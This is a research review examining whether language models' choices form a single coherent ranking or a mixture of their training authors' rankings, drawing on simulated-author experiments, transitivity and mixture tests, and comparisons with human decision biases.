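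It doesn't explain the top row, however. Even in societies whose authors compared any players they had ranked, the models were typically 34 to 42 points away from 50% on pairs that no author had an opinion about, so they could not have copied these beliefs from any author. They may have combined one author's claim that A is taller than B with another's that B is taller than C, or they may have guessed.

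### Contradictions and where they came from

Betz and Richardson then examined sets of three statements that can't all be true. They required a model's two weakest beliefs in each set to add up to no more than 1. Beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 pass, while 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 fail by 0.2. This rule is stricter than the mixture test, which the two-thirds majorities in Condorcet's example pass even though they fail here. Failing the rule is therefore no evidence against a mixture. A set can also fail without a majority cycle, as beliefs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 do.

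Some models broke the rule in as many as one in five cases. Every author was consistent, so the contradictions must have come either from combining the authors' views or from learning them badly. To find out which, Betz and Richardson compared how often each model broke the rule with how often its society's vote shares broke it, and found a correlation of 0.54. They conclude, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that the models contradicted themselves because they had combined their authors' judgments one sentence at a time.

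I think that is too strong. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models (0.54²), and even that part may not come from the contradictions in the vote shares. Authors who disagree a lot produce more contradictory vote shares, but their texts may also be harder to learn, which would lead to more errors. A better test would check whether a model contradicts itself on the same sets of statements as the vote shares do. But the vote shares are an imperfect prediction because of how they treat silent authors, and a better prediction might raise the correlation.

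The experiment also doesn't separate the two routes to a cycle described in premise 3. All the authors in a society wrote the same number of texts, but they didn't all rank the same players. If one author ranked only A and B, another only B and C, and a third only C and A, each question has a different expert, and a model could be certain of all three statements in a cycle. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from context switching rather than from a vote among the same people.

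### Training a model on its own arguments

Betz and Richardson also tried to remove the contradictions. They took the idea from reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls proposed for revising one's beliefs step by step until they support each other. At each of 600 steps, the software selected some of the model's strong beliefs and had the model continue writing from them. It kept the texts to which the model assigned the highest probability and trained the model on their sentences, without ever checking whether the texts were consistent.

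In diverse societies of 15 authors who compared only nearby players, this reduced violations from about 15% to less than 4%. Training for longer on the authors' original texts did not produce a similar improvement. Models that began with many contradictions improved the most. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, the research group's own summary, describes the inconsistencies as substantially reduced, "if not fully resolved".

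Betz and Richardson's explanation is that the models had learned to argue. Suppose a model believes that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, but also that C is taller than A. If it starts writing from the first two beliefs, it may then write that A is taller than C, because the texts it was trained on drew such conclusions. Training on this sentence then weakens the third belief. The generated texts contained far more sentences that followed from earlier ones than sentences that contradicted them. They also contained sentences to which the model assigned a low probability when queried about them separately. The explanation would also explain the good results in diverse societies, since authors who disagreed about every player's height still argued by the same rules.

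A model could also avoid contradictions by becoming unsure about everything, since beliefs of 50% never break the rule. Overconfident models became much less confident at the start of self-training, which may account for some of the early improvement. But their confidence then rose again while contradictions kept declining, so lower confidence doesn't explain the later improvement.

The method resembles a solution List and Pettit discuss, in which a group votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows. The climate experts would then have to predict 2°C of warming, although two thirds of them reject it. They could equally keep the majority's conclusion and drop one of the premises. Logic doesn't determine which belief to drop, and in self-training the choice may depend on which beliefs the model starts writing from. Betz and Richardson call the final beliefs "epistemically superior", but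 their simulated players had no true heights, so the experiment could measure only consistency. Applied to values, the same method might produce a perfectly consistent model with views that most of the authors it learned from would reject.

### A second experiment by the same researchers

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained 60 more models, each on the texts of 15 authors. Their slightly different rule required a model to believe a conclusion at least as strongly as the product of its beliefs in the two premises. Some models broke this rule more than 15% of the time, and self-training again reduced the violations.

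This time they also placed the premises directly before the question. Given that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, an ideal imitator would assign a probability close to 1 to A being taller than C. Adding the premises nearly always raised the probability a model assigned to the conclusion. But if that probability had been very low without the premises, it often stayed far below 1. Including earlier statements in the context therefore doesn't guarantee consistent answers, even from a model trained only on consistent texts.

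The researchers also taught the models a new statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued to train on their own texts accepted the statement and adjusted related beliefs without becoming much less consistent. Models that trained on the new statement alone also accepted it, but their other beliefs became highly inconsistent.

### From artificial rankings to real models

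The simulated authors had beliefs about an order, not desires. This difference matters less than it may seem, because the relation words had no fixed meaning. If "is taller than" meant "is better than", every training text and result would stay the same. But a model that writes that A is better than B might still pick B when asked to choose, and the experiments didn't test choices.

The artificial language is a more serious limitation. It has only one kind of sentence. Real authors hedge, quote their opponents and reveal who they are, so their text gives a model many more clues about whose views to imitate. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that they don't know how much of the inconsistency in real models comes from combining judgments. Nobody else appears to have replicated their experiment, or tried it in natural language or with a current type of model.

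Some later studies use parts of this design. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pre-training of existing language models on texts in which a controlled share of the statements, such as 10%, 50% or 90%, was false, and measured how the models' beliefs shifted. The same method could test vote shares in natural language if the statements were logically linked. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trains new models with up to 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only counted authors would favor neither solution. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops reflective equilibrium into algorithms for large language models and links it to greater accuracy, a link that the artificial rankings could not test.

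Current models contradict themselves in ways that resemble the discursive dilemma. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested how models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether a scenario broke any of a set of rules. The models' overall verdicts almost always agreed with their judgments of the individual rules when they gave both in the same response, but every model was substantially inconsistent when it judged each rule separately. Random errors could produce the same pattern, though. If a model wrongly reports a violation of each rule 5% of the time, its separate judgments will contradict a correct overall verdict in about 40% of scenarios that break none of ten rules.

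Other contradictions can't come from a vote. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that simulated agents based on language models gave incompatible probabilities to complementary descriptions of the same claim. Consistent authors with fixed weights couldn't cause this, because whatever share of them accepts a claim, the rest reject it. The cause must be something else, such as context switching or an error in handling negation.

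## Whether the choices of current models look like a mixture

Researchers can check whether a real model's choices follow the pattern that a mixture of rankings would produce, though they can't compare those choices with a vote among the people who wrote its training text, the way Betz and Richardson did in simulation. The results so far seem to conflict. In some studies a single ranking predicts nearly all of a model's choices, and in others neither a single ranking nor any fixed-weight mixture fits.

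### Evidence for a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a person being happy for ten minutes, from a list of 510. They fitted a standard statistical model that gives each outcome one score and adds random error. It fit the choices well, and it fit the choices of larger models better. This poses a difficulty for the argument that training on many authors makes preferences incoherent, because larger models imitate the writers in their training data more closely and so should, if anything, reproduce more of their disagreement.

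Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The models chose between saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and enacting different policies, with 136 to 168 options of each kind. They fitted one scale per model and kind of option to 95% of the pairs, then used it to predict the choices in the other 5%. The predictions were correct 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%.

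Many of those choices were easy, however. Except for the policies, each option was to save a certain number of people from a particular group, and hardly any author would rather save one Hindu than a thousand Buddhists. Accuracy was highest for religions (98.6%) and lowest for policies (92.1%), which authors disagree about far more. The policies included a nationwide ban on abortion and a $2 trillion Green New Deal.

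The models also answered at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so the choices don't show how often it would have answered differently. For example, the earlier mixture has 60% of its weight on the ranking ABC. At temperature 0, all of its choices would match ABC, even though 40% of the weight is on other rankings.

The wrong predictions leave some room for cycles, because a single ranking can get two of the three choices in any cycle right. If the 5.6% of wrong predictions fell on pairs at random, about 5% of all triples would form cycles, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. The real figure is probably lower, because wrong predictions tend to involve options of nearly equal value, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking doesn't create a cycle. Zhou and Ackerman also report that their transitivity checks passed. So the models clearly have a strong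 overall order, but a mixture of rankings that mostly agree would have one too.

It is also unclear how much that ranking matters outside such questions. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, a panel of three other models preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time when it had a preference, which is no different from chance. Urging the models to do their best raised the figure to 76.8%. The evidence on whether a model has one ranking or several comes from its answers to forced choices and may not apply to what it does elsewhere.

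### Graded options

When an option improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often as before. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. For example, the versions of one outcome described ten minutes of happiness, ranging from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy of the person's life. They compared each of the seven versions, including the original, with 30 unrelated outcomes.

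When choosing between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when each of the seven versions was paired with an unrelated outcome, the rate at which the models picked it rose or stayed level at each step up in only 59.5% of cases on average. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from the researchers' lab, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between happiness and saving one alligator. The model picked happiness less often at the fourth level than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

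A fixed-weight mixture explains these reversals no better than a single ranking does. If all authors prefer more intense happiness to less, everyone who would choose the milder happiness over the alligator would also choose the stronger happiness, so the share choosing happiness can't fall as its intensity rises. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because it never makes the larger of two probabilities the smaller. The reversals must come from weights that change with the question, from errors in making the comparison, or from authors who disagree about whether more intense happiness is better.

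Noise may explain some of the pattern. Scores were lowest for outcomes about personal freedom and religion, at around 40%, and highest for saving lives and species, at 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. Ajayi and colleagues attribute the difference to disagreement in the training text, and argue that noise would have affected all topics equally. But noise affects scores most when two options are nearly tied, while an option that wins every time passes at all seven levels, however noisy the model is.

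The test is also very strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. This matters most for the lowest score, 10.1%, which belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, the only model without post-training. MINT reads this model's probabilities directly but counts the other models' choices at temperature 0. Those counts often tie at 0 or 20 out of 20, and ties pass. Probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip fails. A curve without reversals fitted the base model's probabilities about as well as such curves fitted any other model's choices. The low score is therefore weak evidence that models without post-training are superpositions of many personas, though MINT calls it strong support for that view.

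Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence rises with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning (74.3% versus 58.6%) and without (54.1% versus 41.3%). Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Values in dollars

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a person whose tastes the prompt described. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for one item. In others, they listed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. The two kinds of answers should agree. For example, if the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $350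 for another, and both cost $250, then raising the second price by $50 should make the person indifferent.

The researchers asked every question 15 times in separate conversations and averaged the answers. For each of the six models, no single set of dollar values could reproduce all the averages. The best-fitting values were typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers in 2% to 13% of the comparisons.

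A mixture should pass this test. If one author values the two flights at $300 and $350 and another values them at $200 and $300, the average values are $250 and $325. The $75 gap between them is the average of the authors' gaps, $50 and $100. So the failures found by Ford and colleagues count against a fixed-weight mixture of consistent people too, at least if the answers follow the model's own probabilities, since sharpening could shift the averages. Different weights for the two kinds of question would explain the failures, and so would a tendency to stay close to any price in the prompt, since only the second kind of question listed prices.

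### A mixture fitted to seven open models

Chawla and colleagues tested directly whether several rankings describe a model's choices better than one. They used seven open-weight models and four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task many times, with four versions of the instructions and both orders of presentation, and with random letters as labels.

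The researchers first checked strong stochastic transitivity. They estimated how large the violations would be if each item had one score and every comparison added independent errors of the same typical size. The real violations were larger than this estimate in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Temperature can't cause these violations when the answer is one letter, because it doesn't change the order of the three probabilities.

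Errors of unequal size, however, could be mistaken for a mixture. Suppose a model always ranks Phoenix as larger than Boston, but its estimate of Denver's size is very uncertain. It might pick Boston over Denver 60% of the time and Phoenix over Denver 75% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick Phoenix over Denver at least as often as it picks Phoenix over Boston, which is 100% of the time. The model fails this test even though it ranks the cities on a single scale, with one uncertain entry.

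Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Each ranking gives every item a score, and the closer two items' scores are, the less decisively the model chooses between them. The fit also treats a share of the answers as coin tosses, because models sometimes decline to choose or say they are picking at random. They summarized the rankings' weights as an effective number of rankings. Two equally weighted rankings count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

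| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

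(Asterisks mark fits in which the estimation procedure did not settle properly.)

The human figure comes from the pooled answers of many people to the same moral dilemmas. The human ranking with the most weight (59%) favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another (26%) favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The single ranking of Gemma 4 31B resembles the first (a correlation of 0.68). But the two main rankings of Gemma 3 12B match neither, which would be surprising if a model's rankings were simply the moral views of large groups of people.

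The highest numbers may be inaccurate. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so the procedure may simply have used every ranking available. In tests on simulated data, it recovered up to four rankings well but became less reliable with five.

The number of rankings also does not track the size of the inconsistency. With the wording and order held fixed, Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the moral dilemmas by more than GPT-OSS 20B did, although the fitted mixture had one ranking for Gemma and nearly four for GPT-OSS. Something other than the fitted mixture must have produced Gemma's violations.

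### Predictions, and rankings of facts

Adding rankings always gives a description more freedom to fit the data. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin tosses. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and city populations.

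Chawla and colleagues explain the weaker results in those two tasks by saying that one ranking was nearly enough, but their fits suggest otherwise for several models. The effective number of rankings is 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, and more than 1.6 for five of the seven models on jokes. When the extra rankings add little to the predictions, the fit is weak evidence that the model contains them. Where the mixture did predict better, it beat only descriptions that give each item a single score. A description with several scores per item, or with correlated errors, might have done as well.

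The two factual tasks raise a further problem, because their answers don't depend on values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings of American cities by population, which together have 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main one, while Denver's real position is 19th. Authors may disagree about city sizes, but few can think that Denver is the third-largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the pluralism they see in the moral dilemmas. Their method can't make that distinction, though, since it finds several rankings in both cases. It represents an uncertain entry on a single scale, like Denver in the example with Phoenix and Boston, as several rankings that put Denver in different places.

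### A stricter test with moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests whether any fixed-weight mixture could have produced a model's choices. The researchers took seven principles from moral psychology: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They asked five models which of two one-sentence scenes was morally worse. Each scene showed someone violating one principle, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a man forbidding his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model.

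The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off, so there was no sampling error. They checked whether the majority choices in each set formed a ranking, whether every choice agreed with that ranking at least 90% of the time, and whether some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles reproduced the measured probabilities exactly.

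| Sets passed, out of 12 | Majority choices form a ranking | Every choice at least 90% | Some mixture fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Both main results show more consistency than the raw counts suggest. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices among seven options contain no cycle, so finding no cycle in 36 of the 60 sets is far more order than chance would produce. Passing the mixture test by luck is also unlikely. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* reports that about 5% of all possible choice probabilities for five options fit a mixture, and this share shrinks as options are added. Still, 47 of the 60 sets failed the mixture test.

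The rankings were unstable. Swapping which scene came first changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok rated physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second-least bad in the other. A bias towards one position could create a ranking with no moral content. If every pair listed the principles in the same order, a model that always answered "1" would rank them in that order.

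When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 now passed both the majority test and the mixture test. All four that passed put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini passed even though none of its 12 sets had fitted a mixture. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact.

### What averaging does

If two sets of probabilities each come from a mixture, their average does too, because it comes from the two mixtures combined. But two sets that fail the test for a mixture can also have an average that passes. Suppose that in one order of presentation a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. The triangle inequality requires the first two probabilities minus the third to be at most 1, and here 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. In the other order, the model always makes the opposite choices on the first two pairs and is again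 split on the third, which fails in the same way. The averages are 50% for all three pairs, which passes.

More generally, averages of conflicting answers lie closer to one half, where the test is easier to pass. With three options, probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 always pass, because the left side of the inequality can't exceed 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Probabilities close enough to one half also always pass with seven options.

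Averaging over the two orders of presentation isn't misleading. It is the standard way to remove a position bias, and it leaves the dilemmas unchanged. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to defend, because it combines answers about different scenes. The models may also have been ranking the seriousness of particular acts rather than moral principles, since human raters had judged the physical harm more severe than the disloyalty at every level.

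### Why a mixture helps in one study and fails in the other

Chawla and colleagues reject a single ranking and favor a mixture, while the study of moral principles finds that a single ranking fits more often than a mixture. Part of this conflict arises because the studies define a single ranking differently. Chawla and colleagues require one score per item plus independent errors of equal size, while the other study requires only that the majority choices contain no cycle. A model with one score per item and independent errors would also pass the mixture test, so the 47 failures are evidence against such a model, as Chawla and colleagues' results are.

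The two studies also test different claims about mixtures. Chawla and colleagues show that a mixture predicts better than a single ranking, which could be true even if no mixture fits well. The other study requires an exact fit, so a set of choices that narrowly fails counts the same as one that fails badly. The studies have no models in common either, since one mostly tested small open models and let some of them reason first, while the other tested larger models that answered immediately.

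Pooling choices across prompts may explain more of the conflict than any of these differences. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to the pooled choices from all eight combinations of instructions and presentation order. Half of the instructions gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. If each combination produced its own ranking, the pooled choices would look like a mixture even if the model used only one ranking within each combination. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of strong stochastic transitivity within each combination, and the violations remained. But they don't report fitting mixtures within each combination, so some of the rankings they found may come from differences between the prompts.

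A real mixture of authors could also have failed the stricter test, because post-training may sharpen a model's probabilities even at temperature 1, and sharpened mixtures can fail. The earlier study of the transitivity axiom, in which ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models chose between gambles, gives some support for this. A mixture usually described the choices best, and all 11 clear failures (10 of the mixture test and one of the majority test) came from models with post-training. However, seven of the 11 came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the models without post-training may have passed only because their answers were closer to 50-50.

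The other possibility is that the authors' weights in the mixture change from one pair of scenes to the next. Each pair mentions different wrongs, and a scene about religion or marriage may give more weight to different authors than a scene about a card game does. Sharpening and changing weights can produce similar failures, and the 21 probabilities in a set are too few to distinguish the two.

### A reanalysis that could decide

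The choices that Chawla and colleagues collected could settle much of this question. Their fifty items form 19,600 triples, and a researcher could test each triple against the triangle inequality, holding wording and order fixed and allowing for sampling error. Only triples with probabilities well away from one half would be informative, since the others satisfy the inequality automatically. The researcher would then refit the mixtures with the same wording and order.

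If several rankings remained and the triples passed, a fixed-weight mixture would describe these models well, and pooling could not be the reason. If only one ranking remained, the others came from the prompts. If several remained but many triples failed, the fitted rankings would at best approximate something else. To test whether that was sharpening, the researcher could run the same test at temperature 1 on versions of the models without post-training. Those versions should pass if post-training caused the sharpening, but they should also fail if the mixture's weights change.

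The probabilities from the study of moral principles are public, so anyone could also average them over presentation order alone and measure how far each failing set is from the nearest mixture. Small distances would suggest mild sharpening or failures by small numerical margins. Large distances would be strong evidence against a mixture with fixed weights.

None of these checks would show where a ranking comes from. Neither study traces a ranking to the people who wrote the training text. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they found, and suggest looking for those rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. A more direct test is possible with OLMo 3 7B, one of their seven models, because its developer publishes the training text. A researcher could search that text for people who compare the same items and check whether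 any sizable group of them ranks the items as the model does.

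## Distinguishing aggregation from copied human biases and other causes

A model that makes inconsistent choices may be combining authors who disagree, or imitating authors who were inconsistent themselves. Psychologists have studied human inconsistency for decades, so researchers can compare a model's inconsistencies with those of individual people.

### A reversal that consistent authors can't produce

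In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure money. They then cut both chances to a quarter. Given a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, only 35% chose the safer option. Economists call this switch the common-ratio effect. It breaks independence because, as *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows, each gamble in the second problem is a gamble from the first mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. (The same work shows that the choices can satisfy independence after all if people also care about what they would have received had they chosen differently.)

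The share of people choosing the safer option drops from 80% to 35% between the two problems, so if the same people answered both, at least 45% of them must have switched. A fixed-weight mixture of consistent authors would choose the safer option equally often in both problems. A model that shows the drop has therefore copied it from people or acquired it some other way, for example by averaging authors' valuations.

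Random error is also a poor explanation. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) proves that errors of constant size around one utility scale can weaken a majority when the chances shrink, but never reverse it. The paper therefore recommends counting a common-ratio effect only when the majority changes sides. By that standard, 41% of 143 published experiments show the effect and 7% show the opposite. In a newer set of experiments with more varied amounts and chances, each occurs 10% of the time. The human bias is real but depends heavily on the amounts and chances used, so a fair comparison has to give models the problems on which people reliably switch.

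The apparent strength of a copied bias also depends on temperature. A model that had learned exactly how often Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose each option would, at temperature 1, choose the safer option 80% of the time in the first problem and 35% in the second. At temperature 0, it would always choose the safer option in the first problem and never in the second, so it would look far more biased than the participants.

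### Cycles within one person

Individuals can have cyclic preferences just as groups can, so a cycle alone doesn't show that a model has aggregated many authors' preferences. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked A, B, C for intelligence; B, C, A for looks; and C, A, B for wealth. This is Condorcet's example with criteria in place of voters. Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the pattern produced by always choosing the partner who is better on two of the three criteria. None gave the reverse cycle. May concluded that a person can combine criteria by majority rule, as a group combines its members' votes.

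May's totals also show that the mixture test can miss many inconsistent individuals. A beat B by 39 to 23, B beat C by 57 to 5, and C beat A by 33 to 29. The three winning shares add up to 2.08, which is barely above the limit of 2 and well within sampling error, even though more than a quarter of the students gave cyclic preferences. A model trained on text from many inconsistent authors could similarly pass the test, or nearly pass it.

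In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky looked for cycles in people's repeated choices among five gambles, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Neighboring gambles had such similar chances (7/24 and 8/24, for instance) that people might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles was obvious, so people might choose the better chance instead. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and showed them every pair 20 times. Several made majority choices that formed cycles, and he concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

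Regenwetter and colleagues disagree, because a person who moves between transitive rankings can produce the same majorities. They checked Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one by more than sampling error could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce two or three. Four of 107 sets of group data from earlier studies showed significant violations, where chance would produce about five.

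Counting cycles alone would have been misleading. One student gave 55 cycles in 200 triples of answers, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin tosses, and still passed the mixture test. The student who failed gave only 29 cycles in one set of gambles. Weak preferences produce many cycles by chance, so a few firm preferences that contradict each other are stronger evidence of intransitivity.

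These results don't show that people are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test detects 77% of violations, but they drew those violations at random from all possible patterns, and real human cycles may be subtler. Birnbaum's objection also applies, since people may keep the same ranking for several choices in a row.

A cycle alone doesn't show whether a model's preferences come from many people or one. Someone whose mood changes between three rankings gives the same totals as three people who never change their minds. Someone who picks whichever option is better on most criteria, as May's students seem to have done, can produce a stronger cycle than any fixed-weight mixture of consistent authors. That person's cycle should also persist when all three questions are asked in one conversation, while a cycle from a mixture should disappear. But the cycle of a person with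 changing moods would also disappear if each mood lasted for the whole conversation. To show that a model's rankings come from many people, a researcher would have to match them to groups of real authors.

### How models choose under risk

Early chatbots shared some human biases and lacked others. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models the kinds of gambles that economists use to measure attitudes to risk. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered consistently enough to analyze. Neither model distorted the chances of gains the way people do, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the chances of losses more than people do. In a separate test, all the models that qualified for analysis discounted future money more steeply than people do.

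Newer models fall into two groups. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 stayed below 0.5, but they didn't resemble people much either. The closest match to the human answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.42.

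The conversational models changed their choices when the researchers reordered the options, described gains as losses or asked for an explanation. Describing gains as losses affected them more than the human group. This suggests that copying people doesn't explain all of their inconsistency, though a group's totals can look stable while individuals switch in opposite directions. Comparisons between related open models point to training in mathematical reasoning as the main difference between the two groups of models.

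Tak and colleagues found similar behavior in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. It switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payoff became higher, and it took stated probabilities nearly at face value. A model that chooses this way can't show the common-ratio effect. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 on average, so the model would take the riskier option in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

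Their direct test of independence is less informative. The researchers told models to maximise their monetary gain, and in one example both options had a 33% chance of $10, but the first had a 67% chance of $30 and the second a 67% chance of $20. Anyone who prefers more money to less would pass. The results on risk are better evidence because the researchers gave the model no such goal.

Some of Qwen3-4B's other choices resemble neither those of people nor those of a mixture of people. Its selling price for an object was lower than the price it would pay to buy it, while people's selling prices are usually higher. If every author asks at least as much to sell as they would pay, averaging their prices, whatever the weights, cannot put the selling price below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that post-training for helpfulness teaches models to quote fair prices. Qwen3-4B also required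 less compensation for longer delays, but the larger Qwen3-8B did not, so this may have been a mistake due to the smaller model's size.

### What models learn about people from text

Models might fail to copy human biases because the biases are less visible in writing than in behavior. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict human choices in 9,831 gambling problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected payoff, while people's actual choices correlated at 0.48. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, the correlation was 0.90. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to the human data than its predictions for humans.

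Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that models overestimate how rational people are because they learn from blog posts, news articles and books, where editing has removed writers' mistakes. If so, the preferences that authors express in text may be more coherent than their behavior. But when GPT-4o answered without reasoning, the correlation between its answers and the option with the higher expected payoff was only 0.28. Edited text should have affected those answers too, so step-by-step calculation probably matters more.

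There is also evidence that the wording of a problem can lead a model to show a human bias. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that models followed many of Kahneman and Tversky's predictions in scenarios about geopolitics and sport, but not when the same kind of problem was purely mathematical. A scenario about changing careers reversed the usual effect in every model. The models may have copied biases that people express when writing about particular subjects, or each subject may have led them to imitate different authors, some more cautious than others. Stating the writer's identity in every prompt would help to separate these explanations, because it would limit changes in which authors the models imitate without removing any bias those authors have.

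### Order, wording and random error

A bias towards the first option can produce a cycle by itself. If a researcher asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", a model that always picks the first option appears to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Asking each question in both orders exposes the bias, as it did in the study of moral principles.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the position of the options affects a model's choice most when two options are nearly identical, so position bias is a likely cause of cycles among options that a model values about equally. The models also performed worst on the rule that adding an option should not affect the choice between the existing ones. A mixture can also break this rule. Suppose half the authors favor a carbon tax and half favor a coal ban. Adding a second, almost identical tax splits the first group, so the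 original tax falls from 50% to 25% while the ban stays at 50%. However, the models with severe position bias broke the rule most, so researchers would have to average over every order of the options before treating a violation as evidence of a mixture.

Wording can change a model's probabilities without changing its answers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. People usually avoid the gamble when the outcomes are gains and accept it when they are losses. Jev almost always chose the certain outcome, taking the gamble in only 15 of 500 responses even when the outcomes were losses. But describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points, an effect that a study counting only answers would have missed almost entirely.

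Random error around a single ranking is easier to rule out by repeating the questions. But unequal errors, like those of the model unsure about Denver's size, can still look like a mixture of rankings.

### Must next-word prediction be exploitable?

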